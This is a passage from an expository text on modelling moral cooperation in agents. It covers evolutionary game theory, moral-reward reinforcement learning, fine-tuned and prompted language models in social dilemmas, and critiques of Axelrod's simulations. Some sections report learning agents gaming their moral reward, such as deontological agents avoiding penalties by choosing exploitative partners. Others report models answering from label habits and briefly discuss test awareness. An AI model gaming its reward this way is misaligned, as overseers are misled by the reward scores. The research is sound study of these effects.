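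The Bayesian Reciprocator is impressive because it needs no new rule for a new game. But it has a large advantage over Tit for Tat, since its starting beliefs cover exactly the types of player in the simulation. The Selfish type also doesn't plan ahead and just picks the action with the highest payoff in the current game. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that no player can fake being a Bayesian Reciprocator, because the only way to look like one is to behave like one. But a selfish player that planned ahead could behave like one for eight games and cheat in the ninth.

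The Bayesian Reciprocator also cares only about players of its own type, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a parochial cooperator. Once it is sure that a player is Altruistic, its formula gives that player's payoff no weight. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator treated naive players the same way, and Gauthier's complaint about a "moral monster" applies here too. In private games, Altruistic players have some protection because the agent takes a while to recognise them.

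### Does selection favour fair shares?

The game of dividing a six-slice cake has three equilibria, and only one is fair. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms used replicator dynamics to ask which equilibrium a population would reach.

Two agents whose demands add up to more than six slices get nothing. If equal numbers of agents demand 2, 3 and 4 slices, their average scores are 2, 2 and 1.33. The greedy agents become rarer, which helps the fair ones most, and eventually everyone demands 3.

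If the population starts with 45 per cent demanding 2, 10 per cent demanding 3 and 45 per cent demanding 4, their average scores are 2, 1.65 and 1.8. The fair agents now do worst and die out, leaving a population that is half modest and half greedy, in which both types average 2. Everyone would average 3 in a fair population, but selection can't produce one from this mix because a fair newcomer would average only 1.5.

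Skyrms ran a version with ten slices from thousands of random starting points. About 62 per cent of the runs ended with everybody demanding half, and most of the rest ended with a mixture of people demanding 4 and people demanding 6. He then showed that fair division does much better if agents meet their own kind more often than chance predicts. To check this in the six-slice game, suppose each agent is paired with its own kind with probability *e*, and otherwise with someone at random. In a stable mixture of modest and greedy agents, both must average 2, so a greedy agent must meet a modest one half the time. A fair newcomer also meets a modest agent half the time, and its own kind with probability *e*, so it averages 3(½ + *e*). This is more than 2 if *e* is greater than one sixth.

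The obvious objection is that nothing guarantees that fair agents will tend to meet each other. They gain from doing so, but greedy agents gain from avoiding each other and seeking out modest ones. Justin D'Arms, Robert Batterman and Krzysztof Górny modelled the same game in 1998 and found that Skyrms's account held up under some changes but not others. J. McKenzie Alexander and Skyrms later had agents bargain with their neighbours on a grid and copy whichever did best, and almost every run ended in equal shares. This answers the objection well for people who deal mainly with neighbours, but not for those who deal with strangers.

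Another objection is that demanding half the cake isn't the same as caring about fairness. An agent in this model would demand half even if its partner had baked the cake. *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* partly answers this objection by letting preferences evolve instead of demands, in a more general game, and finds that fairness can evolve there too. It also cites evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Across hundreds of experiments with people, the vast majority of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent. The simulations are consistent with that evidence, but people might also make such offers because they learned fairness from their parents or fear having an offer rejected.

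### Success and moral approval

Greedy agents succeed in evolutionary terms in more than a third of Skyrms's runs, but it would be odd to conclude that greed is right in those runs and wrong in the others. Under the replicator rule, agents that score above the average become more common, even when their spread lowers the average. A population split equally between unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors has an average score of 1.5. Defectors score higher in every generation, so they eventually take over, and everyone then scores 1.

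The same is true of more sophisticated traits. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* argues that people evolved the ability to commit themselves to acts that go against their immediate interests. In some games this ability helps everyone by making people trustworthy. In the ultimatum game, a commitment to reject low offers only gets the person who makes it a larger share of a fixed sum. The paper argues that even commitments that harm the common good can evolve, and therefore predicts that human nature will include evil as well as good.

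Danielson's test of performance is better than counting the agents of each type, because it measures whether moral agents solve a problem that amoral agents can't. A builder can apply it by reporting the whole population's average score along with each type's share. But this score won't settle Danielson's dispute with Gauthier, because the population reaches an average of 2 with or without reciprocal cooperators. The main difference is what happens to the naive agents before then.

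Philipps thought that people should judge the rules by moral concepts that don't come from the simulation, and breed from the rules they approve of. The rules would still have to be robust enough to survive competition, or else morality would be too abstract to be useful. This is a sensible way to produce better agents. A builder could deduct a point whenever a program exploits an unconditional cooperator, which would remove the reciprocal cooperator's advantage over the conditional cooperator. But the conditional cooperator's success would then depend partly on the builder's moral views, so it couldn't be used as evidence that those views are correct.

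## Giving learning agents a moral reward

A moral reward is a number given to an agent for the moral quality of its actions, either added to the game's payoff or kept separate from it. A simple example is deducting a point from programs that exploit unconditional cooperators. In an evolving population, this deduction changes which programs survive. It can also train a single agent that starts with no rule and learns one from its rewards.

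### Learning in a matrix game

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number after each one and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring higher numbers. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses Q-learning, a simple method of this kind, to train agents in repeated two-player games.

Before each move the agent observes a state, which here is the pair of moves the two players made in the previous round. There are four possible states and two actions, so the agent keeps a table of eight numbers. Each number estimates how much reward will follow, now and later, from taking that action in that state. After every round the agent corrects the number it has just relied on:

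new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state − old value)

The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Tennant and colleagues used α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. If all eight estimates are 0 and the agent earns 3 points by defecting against a cooperator, its estimate for defecting in that state rises to 0.01 × 3 = 0.03.

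An agent that always took the action with the higher estimate might never try the other one. So the researchers made their agents move completely at random at first and reduced the randomness steadily to zero over 10,000 rounds.

Agents rewarded only with the game's payoff usually learn to defect under this procedure. While both players move at random, an agent's actions don't affect its partner's next move. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting earns an average of 2 against a random partner and cooperating earns 1, so the estimated value of defecting rises above that of cooperating in every state. As their moves become less random, both players defect more often, and defecting is also the better reply to a defector.

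This is a poor result even by selfish standards. The same selfish learner also played against a fixed Tit for Tat program and learned to defect in every run. The payoffs in this study were 4, 3, 2 and 1, so with γ at 0.9, always defecting against Tit for Tat is worth 4 + 18 = 22, while always cooperating is worth 30. A far-sighted egoist would have cooperated, so the selfish agent in these experiments is a rather weak amoral comparison.

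The outcome also depends on how much the agents explore. When the researchers kept the randomness at 5 per cent from the start, two selfish learners ended in mutual defection in only about a third of the runs. In the rest, one agent kept exploiting the other. The agents settled on whatever had worked in the first few rounds and never learned that the victim could do better.

### Five moral rewards

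Tennant and colleagues compared the selfish agent with five others, which learn from a moral reward and ignore their own payoff except where the formula includes it:

| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | my payoff + your payoff |
| **Deontological** | −ξ if I defect and you cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| **Virtue (equality)** | 1 − (difference between our payoffs ÷ sum of our payoffs) |
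| **Virtue (kindness)** | ξ if I cooperate, otherwise 0 |
| **Virtue (mixed)** | β × equality reward + (1 − β) × kindness reward |

Utilitarianism judges an act by its effect on everyone's total welfare. Deontological ethics judges it by whether it follows a norm, here one that forbids defecting on someone who has just cooperated. Virtue ethics is about character, which the researchers represented with two virtues and a blend of them. They set ξ to 5 and β to one half, and rescaled the kindness reward in the blend to a range of 0 to 1.

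These are the first two rewards in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0:

| Your move, partner's move | Points | Utilitarian | Deontological, if partner last cooperated | Deontological, if partner last defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C, C** | 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **C, D** | 0, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **D, C** | 3, 0 | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| **D, D** | 1, 1 | 2 | −5 | 0 |

Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating adds one point to the players' total whatever the partner does. The agent therefore does best by learning to cooperate unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. The reward also doesn't depend on how the points are divided, so exploiting and being exploited both score 3.

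The utilitarian agent's behaviour depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If the exploited player lost 2 points instead of getting 0, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperating with a defector would give a total of 1 and defecting a total of 2. The agent would then defect on defectors and cooperate with cooperators, like a conditional cooperator.

The deontological reward gives no reason to prefer either move after the partner defects, because both score 0. An agent that chooses a move for each of the four states has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Four of these, including Tit for Tat and unconditional cooperation, avoid the penalty against every partner. Two deontological agents that begin by defecting can also keep defecting forever without breaking the norm.

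The equality reward gives mutual cooperation and mutual defection the same score of 1. It is also affected by changes that make no difference to the game. For example, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, adding one point to every payoff raises the score for exploitation from 0 to 0.4. The kindness reward simply favours unconditional cooperation.

The utilitarian agent constrains itself only in terms of points, as with the penalty for exploiting a fraternity brother. In terms of its own reward, it is playing a privileged game and gives up nothing by cooperating.

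### Pairs of learners in three games

Tennant and colleagues paired the six agents in every combination and ran each pair 100 times in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always ended up cooperating with one another in all three games.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent exploited these four in every run. In Chicken, the selfish and equality agents exploited them in 56 to 57 per cent of runs, and in the Stag Hunt, the selfish agent exploited them in at most 43 per cent. Two selfish agents never cooperated with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they did so in 21 per cent of runs in Chicken.

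The near-even splits in Chicken and the Stag Hunt probably come from the payoffs the researchers chose. In both games, cooperating and defecting each average exactly 3 points against a partner that moves at random, so a selfish learner has no reason to prefer either move in the early rounds. This would also explain why the selfish learner sometimes defected against reliable cooperators in the Stag Hunt, where defecting earns one point less than cooperating. Against a program that cooperated from the beginning, it learned to cooperate every time.

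The equality agent produced less equal outcomes than the agents that were not aiming for equality. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defected against its own kind in half the runs and exploited the four cooperative types in 15 to 20 per cent of runs. The researchers traced the exploitation to unfinished learning, and it disappeared when they extended training to 50,000 rounds. A builder could not have told from the formula that the original 10,000 rounds were too few.

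Mixing the virtues did not produce a sensible compromise. The agent that gave kindness and equality equal weight behaved just like the kind agent and was exploited just as much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it gets a reward of 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and 0.5 for defecting against one, so it cooperates. The agent protected itself only when equality had more than 80 per cent of the weight, and by then it was behaving like a pure equality agent.

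### When agents choose their partners

In the first study, the researchers assigned each agent its partners, but in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) let agents choose their own. They also added four antisocial types, each with the opposite of a moral reward. For example, the aggressive agent gets 5 for defecting, and the anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimize the total payoff.

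Each population had 16 agents, with eight of one type and one of each of the other eight types. In every episode, each agent saw every other agent's last move, chose one agent as a partner and played a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with it. The agents used small neural networks instead of the table of estimates because there were too many possible states to list. The researchers ran each of the nine populations 20 times for 30,000 episodes.

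About 70 per cent of moves were cooperative by the end when utilitarian or kind agents were in the majority. With a deontological majority, the figure was only about 60 per cent, although those agents cooperated almost all the time. They had learned to choose antisocial partners, especially the aggressive and anti-utilitarian agents, who then exploited them.

The reward explains this behaviour. The agents still made 5 per cent of their moves at random, so even one that had learned to cooperate defected by accident about once in 40 games. Such an accident brings a penalty of 5 with a cooperative partner, but no penalty with a partner that has just defected. An agent can therefore avoid the penalty entirely by having no cooperative partners.

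Deontological agents often earned high moral rewards, but they earned the fewest game points of any type, and the aggressive agents did especially well when playing with them. If the builder had reported only the moral reward, the experiment would have looked like a success.

The equality agents, which had looked unreliable in pairs, made selfish agents more cooperative. Selfish agents defected nearly all the time in most populations, but cooperated on almost 40 per cent of moves when equality agents were the majority. The equality agents themselves cooperated only about 40 per cent of the time.

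### Fine-tuning a language model

A language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing about fairness and strategy before it plays its first game. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether moral rewards could change how such a model plays. They fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model.

The researchers gave the model a description of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that included the payoffs (4, 3, 1 and 0) and both players' last moves. The model had to answer "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect), and lost 6 points for any other answer. The researchers left out the game's name and the words "cooperate" and "defect" to make the model less likely to repeat text about the Prisoner's Dilemma from its earlier training. The model trained for 1,000 episodes against either Tit for Tat or a second copy of itself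 that was also learning, and the researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

The model learned to defect when its reward was the game's payoff, even against Tit for Tat, where steady cooperation would have earned it 3 points a round instead of 1. With the utilitarian reward, it learned to cooperate. With the deontological reward, which now carried a penalty of 3, it almost never defected against a partner that had just cooperated.

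A fourth reward added the deontological penalty to the game's payoff. After a partner has cooperated, defecting gains 1 point from the game but incurs a 3-point penalty, so cooperating is better by 2. After a partner has defected, there is no penalty, so defecting is better by 1. Copying the partner's last move, a strategy called Tit for Tat, therefore earns the most in any single round. The trained model cooperated about half the time overall and avoided defecting on cooperators, roughly as expected from this calculation.

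To test whether the model could unlearn selfish play, the researchers trained it on the game's payoff for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. It became more cooperative, but not quite as cooperative as models trained on the moral reward throughout. In later tests, the two kinds of model played similarly. This is encouraging for correcting existing models, though 500 episodes is a short period of selfish training to undo.

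The researchers then tried the models on four other games, with the new labels "action3" and "action4" and a partner that moved at random. The deontological model kept following its norm in all of them. The utilitarian model cooperated almost all the time, whatever the game. This works well in the Stag Hunt, but another of the games gives each player 4 for mutual defection, 1 for mutual cooperation and nothing otherwise. Against a random partner, defecting there produces an average total of 4 and cooperating produces 1, so a real utilitarian would defect. The model had learned to cooperate because that maximised the total in its training game, and it kept cooperating in a game where that reduced the total.

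Two more tests suggest that the habit was partly about labels. When "action1" and "action2" swapped meanings, the selfish model looked moral and the moral models looked worse, because each kept giving its usual answer. When the researchers reversed both the rows and columns of the payoff table, the selfish model again appeared more cooperative than the moral ones. The success with "action3" and "action4" is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems, because a model could pass by treating the lower number as the cooperative action. Even the deontological model's good record could come from repeating whichever label the partner used last.

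### Virtue agents in a commons

The virtue agents in these experiments have a virtue only in the sense that their reward is defined in terms of one. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, built virtues into the agents themselves. Each agent has three virtues (courage, generosity and honesty), and each virtue is a number from −1 (too little) to 1 (too much). The scale follows Aristotle's idea that a virtue is a mean between two extremes.

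A hundred agents live on an island surrounded by four other islands, only one of which has food at any time. They have to cross bridges to find it, and on each outward crossing they have a 10 per cent chance of falling into the water. An agent can ask another where the food is, call for help when drowning, or beg for food. The other agent's honesty, courage or generosity determines how it responds. The responding agent then adjusts that virtue according to whether the act brought it closer to what it counts as flourishing.

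Stenseke compared three ideas of flourishing over 1,000 cycles, with and without a rule that let agents copy more successful ones. Averaged over ten runs, his index of deaths came out as follows:

| What counts as flourishing | Learning alone | Learning and copying |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-interest** | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| **Praise without blame** | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| **A mixture of selfish and selfless aims** | 1.84 | 1.80 |

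Agents that did not learn scored 2.45. The mixed agents succeed by Danielson's test of performance because they solve a survival problem that selfish agents make worse. Copying successful agents did not help the selfish population, because the most successful agents were the most selfish.

Agents that sought praise did only a little better than agents that learned nothing, and the rules for rescue help explain why. The strength of the current is a random number from −1 to 1, and a rescue is certain to succeed at −1 and certain to fail at 1. A failed rescue kills both agents. Always attempting a rescue averages one death per call for help, the same as never attempting one, because half the attempts succeed and half kill two. Attempting a rescue only when the current is below 0 lowers the average to 0.75.

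The best level of courage is therefore exactly 0, halfway between the extremes. The agents did learn something, but the rules of their world already had Aristotle's mean built in.

Stenseke acknowledges other limits. Each kind of situation calls for only one virtue, so honesty never conflicts with generosity. Judging virtue by the death rate is utilitarian and leaves out values such as equality and respect. Every population pursued a single idea of flourishing, so the experiments did not test whether the mixed agents could survive among selfish ones.

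### Language models in moral dilemmas

Most language models have never been trained with a moral reward in matrix games, but their general training has given them habits that show up when they play. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games. Each game had a neutral version with no moral content and other versions about reporting earnings honestly to a business partner, protecting users' privacy, or making a household cleaner without harming the environment.

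In the privacy version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two companies compete for users. If one trains its model on data that violates privacy, it gets 75 per cent of the users. If both do, a scandal reduces the number of new users for everyone. The researchers didn't tell the models what goal to pursue.

Every model cooperated more when the game had a moral context. GPT-4o's average cooperation rate rose from 20 to 68 per cent, while Qwen-3-235B's rose from 0 to 8 per cent, the lowest of the nine models. GPT-4o-mini's was the highest, at 76 per cent. Cooperation fell when a low payoff could end the game early, and it was lower in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game. It was usually highest when cheating would harm a business partner and lowest when it would harm users' privacy.

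These percentages measure morality imperfectly because they count every cooperative move as moral. The models played against one partner that always cooperated and another that always defected, so Tit for Tat would score about 50 per cent, well below an unconditional cooperator. That seems too low in the contract game, where retaliation affects only the partner who cheated. It's more reasonable in the other two games, because polluting a river in reply to a rival's pollution harms people who did nothing wrong.

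Backmann and colleagues also report that payoffs fell as morality rose. Their payoff measure compares each move with the best and worst available in that round, and in these games the moral move is always the worst for the player. The two scores therefore have to move in opposite directions, so this finding follows mostly from the payoff measure and the choice of games.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a much larger set of 1,535 one-shot scenarios, with stakes such as an arms race in autonomous weapons. Two copies of the same model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of cases overall, but in only 47 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2 per cent.

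The researchers also tried changing the situation, for instance by letting the players exchange messages or sign contracts. This helped on average, but in Chicken it raised the crash rate from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. Once a model learned that the other driver would swerve, it often drove straight. Philipps's claim that promises win cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Chicken seems to apply to language models too.

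### Wording, payoffs and familiar games

A program such as Tit for Tat makes the same move however the game is described, but a language model's choice may depend on the wording. Backmann and colleagues tested this by rewriting the prompts for two of their set-ups in three ways. The share of moral choices changed by an average of only 1.8 percentage points.

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found far larger effects. They had pairs of models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and varied how the prompt presented each player's persona, the character the model was supposed to adopt. In GPT-5.2, a plain and a more descriptive version of the same persona produced cooperation rates of 98 and 23 per cent. The largest difference between formats was 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

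It mattered less whether the game was described in neutral, moral or risk terms. The largest difference was 19 points in GPT-5.2 and 3 in Claude Haiku 4.5. The layout of a character description can matter more than moral language, which is awkward for anyone studying machine morality.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they changed different parts of the prompt and tested different models. Ye and colleagues also found that a partner can magnify the effect of a prompt change. Changing the persona moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against fixed programs, but by 75 points against another copy of itself. If a few words make one player defect slightly more often, the other may defect in response, and the difference grows from round to round.

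*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports that models in two social dilemmas shifted towards a choice already filled in in the prompt. The wording of this default mattered more than which model was used. Models followed the default less when told they could change it, and more when it was phrased as an instruction.

Stating payoffs as numbers itself affects what models choose. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to their Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories, the share of choices that maximised the total payoff fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium move in the Prisoner's Dilemma 91 per cent of the time.

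One explanation is that numbers lead a model to calculate its own advantage. Another is that the model recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma and gives the textbook answer, which is to defect. The experiment doesn't show which is right. The researchers found signs of test awareness in only 0.34 per cent of samples of the models' written reasoning, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a model can recognise a famous game without suspecting a test.

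Tennant and colleagues sensibly left out the game's name, but a model could still recognise the well-known pattern of payoffs. A better check would be to swap the 3 and the 2, which turns the game into a Stag Hunt, and change nothing else. A model that worked from the payoffs should then become more willing to cooperate, while one that had matched the table to a familiar example might defect as before.

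### What changes when the rule is learned

The programmer of Tit for Tat specifies how it responds to a betrayal, whereas a learning agent learns its response through training, using rewards its designer chose. The moral judgement is still the designer's. A deontological agent avoids defecting on cooperators because the researchers chose a norm against doing so and a penalty for breaking it.

But the reward doesn't fully determine the rule. When two moves score the same, which one the agent learns depends on the details of training. The deontological agent defended itself in half its runs against a program that always defected, yet Tennant and colleagues found that the selfish learner exploited it every time. The norm doesn't specify how to treat a defector, so both results are consistent with it.

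The reward also usually has no role after training. A trained utilitarian agent picks the move with the higher of two stored numbers, without adding up the two players' payoffs. In Moor's terms it is therefore still an implicit ethical agent, and it will keep cooperating if the payoffs change and it isn't retrained.

A critic can still work out a small learner's rule from its table of eight numbers. Comparing the two numbers for each state gives a four-letter rule, which is as easy to read as the automaton for Tit for Tat. A fine-tuned language model has no such table. The researchers discovered that their utilitarian model had learned to favour cooperation, rather than the larger total, only because they gave it a game in which cooperating did not produce the larger total.

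## Checking whether the result holds beyond the original set-up

Researchers can test a hand-written agent, like a trained one, by changing the game or anything else in the demonstration that could have been different, such as the opponents, the payoffs, the chance of a mistake, the length of the run or the code. They have tried all of these changes on Axelrod's models. According to Arnold, almost the only general conclusion that still holds is that players cooperate because of what they expect to happen later.

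### Different opponents and payoffs

The result of Axelrod's tournaments depended on which rules people entered. A builder can avoid this by setting a limit on complexity and entering every rule within it. Automata with at most two states can follow 26 rules. Two are unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. In the others, one state cooperates and the other defects. From each state, each of the other player's two moves leads to one of the two states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to connect them. Four of these never leave the starting state, so they duplicate the unconditional rules. The other 12 can start with either cooperation or defection, which gives 24 rules.

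Arnold reports that when all 26 programs compete in an evolving population, the unforgiving Grim Trigger wins, which did worse than any other nice program in Axelrod's second tournament. Binmore had described the same win in 1994.

For example, one of the 26 automata defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. Tit for Tat punishes it once, and then both players get 2 a round. Grim Trigger keeps defecting and gets 3 a round, because this partner never retaliates. Many of the other automata are nearly as easy to exploit. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a long match against each of the 26, Grim Trigger averages 2.12 points a round, the unconditional defector 2.00 and Tit for Tat only 1.60. Once the easily exploited automata have died out, the unconditional defector has none left to exploit, while Grim Trigger still gets 2 a round from every partner that never defects first.

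Many of Axelrod's entrants wrote programs that respond to punishment, so forgiving those programs was a good strategy. Most two-state automata were not designed for a purpose. Axelrod's advice to be forgiving therefore looks sound only for a population that learns from retaliation.

Smaller changes can alter the result just as much. Tit for Tat won when Arnold ran a population of ten strategies. He then added a program that estimates how likely it is to be punished for defecting and cooperates only if that probability is above 0.9. With this program included, the unconditional defector came first and Grim Trigger second.

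In another run, with seven strategies and Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Tit for Tat led after 50 generations with 38 per cent of the population. When Arnold raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 3.5, which left the order of the payoffs unchanged, the unconditional cooperator led instead, also with 38 per cent. A builder who had run only the second version could have concluded that unconditional cooperation is the more successful strategy.

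### Mistakes

Axelrod also advised players not to be envious. Lahno (2000), in *In Defense of Moderate Envy*, replied that Tit for Tat is itself somewhat envious, though inconsistently, and constructed two variants of it. Arnold describes a strategy of Lahno's called ENVY, which makes sure that it defects at least as often as its partner. The simplest way to write such a rule is:

```
if I have defected at least as often as the other player:
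    return "cooperate"
otherwise:
    return "defect"
```

As long as nobody makes a mistake, this rule plays exactly like Tit for Tat. It falls behind by one whenever the partner defects, and catches up by defecting in the next round. The difference appears when a player defects by accident, as player A does here in round 3:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
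| **Tit for Tat, player A** | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| **Tit for Tat, player B** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| **Envious rule, player A** | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| **Envious rule, player B** | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |

Two Tit for Tat players keep taking turns defecting. With the envious rule, B retaliates once, which levels the count, and both go back to earning 2 a round.

Neither player has a reason to depart from the rule after such an accident. B gets 3 by retaliating and would get only 2 by not retaliating. A gets 0 in round 4 by accepting the punishment. It could get 1 by defecting again, but it would then get 0 in round 5 instead of 2. The gain of 1 isn't worth the later loss of 2 if the chance of another round is at least one half.

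Game theorists call a pair of strategies subgame perfect if each is still a best reply to the other after any sequence of moves, including moves that neither strategy would have made. Lahno attributes the variants' greater stability under noise to their being subgame perfect or nearly so. Arnold concludes that ENVY usually does about as well as Tit for Tat and is more robust against random disturbances. This counts fairly strongly against Axelrod's advice, although "envy" is too harsh a name for a rule that stops as soon as the two players are even.

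### Longer runs and rewritten code

In a 1986 paper, Axelrod used a simulation to test whether punishment could sustain a norm of cooperation. Each of 20 agents had a boldness, which determined how readily it defected, and a vengefulness, its chance of punishing a defection it saw. When an agent defected, it gained 3 points and every other agent lost 1. When an agent punished a defector, the punisher lost 2 points and the defector lost 9. Agents that scored well had more offspring, with occasional mutations.

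Axelrod concluded that the norm would usually collapse, because punishing lowers an agent's own payoff and agents do better by leaving it to others. He then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who sees a defection and lets it pass. The norm became established in all five runs of this version, each lasting 100 generations. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

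In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rewrote the program from Axelrod's description and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed, regardless of the initial conditions.

The norm fails because punishment is so effective at deterring defection. If everybody always punishes, an agent that defects first gains 4 points relative to each of the others, since it gets 3 and they lose 1. If each of the 19 others sees the defection with probability *s*, the defector then loses 19 × 9 × *s* = 171*s* points on average, while each of the others loses 2*s* by punishing. Punishment therefore sets the defector back by 169*s* relative to each of them, and it comes out ahead only if *s* is below 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent. So the few defections that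 still happen are ones that hardly anybody sees. In this model, the chance of seeing someone fail to punish is the same as the chance of seeing the original defection, so agents that fail to punish nearly always go unpunished too. Vengefulness therefore declines, which makes boldness safer, and the norm eventually disappears.

Oddly, the norm survived in almost all runs when Galan and Izquierdo raised the temptation from 3 points to 10. The higher temptation raises the threshold to 11/169, about 6.5 per cent, so agents see more defections and have more chances to catch those who fail to punish defectors.

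Other changes made the norm collapse sooner. In a single round of Axelrod's model, an agent can gain 3 points from defecting, lose up to 171 through punishment, and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo thought it unrealistic that people would punish a failure to punish as severely as the offence itself. When they divided the points that both punisher and punished lose in this second kind of punishment by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. It also collapsed quickly when they chose parents by picking two agents at random and copying the one with the higher score. This rule is as reasonable as Axelrod's, which they could not reproduce with certainty because he hadn't explained how he kept the population at 20.

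Galan and Izquierdo insist that their paper is not a critique of Axelrod, since nobody had the necessary computing power in 1986. Axelrod literally showed that metanorms can sustain cooperation for 100 generations, and that is still true. But the model doesn't specify how long a generation is in any real society, so nobody can tell whether 100 generations is long enough to matter.

### Assumptions buried in the program

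In the metanorms model, a single number, vengefulness, controls both how often an agent punishes defectors and how often it punishes those who fail to punish them. An agent therefore can't do the first without the second. If it could, it would avoid punishment itself without giving up any payoff to punish non-punishers. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last in the long run without this link. The metanorm was supposed to explain why people punish defectors, but the model assumes part of the answer by linking the two kinds of punishment.

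Axelrod's tournaments also have the hidden assumption that players cannot leave a partner. Rudolf Schüßler's simulation removed it. In Arnold's simplified version, defectors leave as soon as their partner retaliates and look for a new victim, while cooperators leave after the first defection. Being free to leave helps defectors less than it might seem, because cooperators who find each other stay together. The agents looking for a partner are therefore mostly defectors, so a defector that leaves one partner usually gets another defector. The population settles with many cooperators and a few defectors.

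The result on cooperation therefore holds under this check, although Axelrod's explanation of it needs revising. Cooperation can work even when players are free to leave each other, as long as a good partner is hard to replace.

A builder can find such assumptions by checking whether the claim needs each number and line of code, then changing those it doesn't need. Numbers that serve two purposes deserve particular suspicion, as does anything an agent cannot do.

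### The dispute over data

The checks so far compare one simulation with another. In *How Models Fail* (2015), Arnold complains that hardly anyone has compared the simulations with anything else. He points to *Twenty Years on* (2000), a review in which Hoffmann admits that Axelrod's results are somewhat sensitive to his assumptions but considers the work a valuable general framework that applies to "a host of realistic scenarios". The only scenario he cites there is Milinski's stickleback study, which Milinski himself had by then backed away from.

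Arnold also went through a 1997 survey of animal cooperation by the biologist Lee Dugatkin. The survey lists more than two dozen variants of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but Arnold found no case in it where any of them had been applied successfully. Another biologist, Peter Hammerstein, wrote in 2003 that most repeated interactions between animals don't even correspond to repeated games.

Ashworth's explanation of the trench truces also includes sympathy for the men opposite, shared breakfast times and spells of bad weather. Arnold points out that anyone using Axelrod's model has to reduce all of these to four payoffs, whose values they can only guess.

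In a review of Arnold's 2008 book *Explaining Altruism*, which made an earlier version of this argument, the philosopher Kevin Zollman objects to the requirement that an explanatory simulation include every known relevant cause. Physicists use frictionless planes and point masses, which fail that test, and they leave causes out to study the remaining ones in isolation. Zollman adds that simulations did inspire some laboratory experiments on cooperation, including one that Milinski co-wrote in 2000. He also suggests that fragile results may be accurate, because altruism often fails to evolve, as rush-hour driving shows, and a model in which it nearly always succeeded would be suspicious.

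The point about rush hour is good, but it helps only if researchers can tell which conditions apply in a given case. The same problem weakens the comparison with physics. An engineer can measure friction and decide it is small enough to ignore, but nobody has managed to measure what a stickleback gains when its partner swims alongside.

Fields (2018), in *Empirical Support and Relevance for Models of the Evolution of Cooperation*, thinks Arnold is wrong to say that models of cooperation lack empirical support. His counterexample is the 2011 models of the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, which are based on ethnography, biology and psychological experiments. Arnold had already questioned how this school uses evidence. He pointed to the philosopher Francesco Guala, who found that an earlier article by Bowles and Gintis cited a study in support of a claim about punishment among early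 humans that the study does not endorse. Guala's finding suggests that Fields's counterexample needs a closer look at how the models use their sources, though it doesn't refute Fields, since using data badly in one article is different from never using any.

Fields has his own criticism, which may matter more to people who build machines. Every agent in these models starts with the ability to cooperate or defect. The models can therefore show how cooperation persists or breaks down, but they show very little about what an agent needs in order to cooperate in the first place. A robot can move its wheels or arms, but it has no ready-made action for cooperating, so something has to work out which of its possible movements would help anybody.

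### A robot that rescues others

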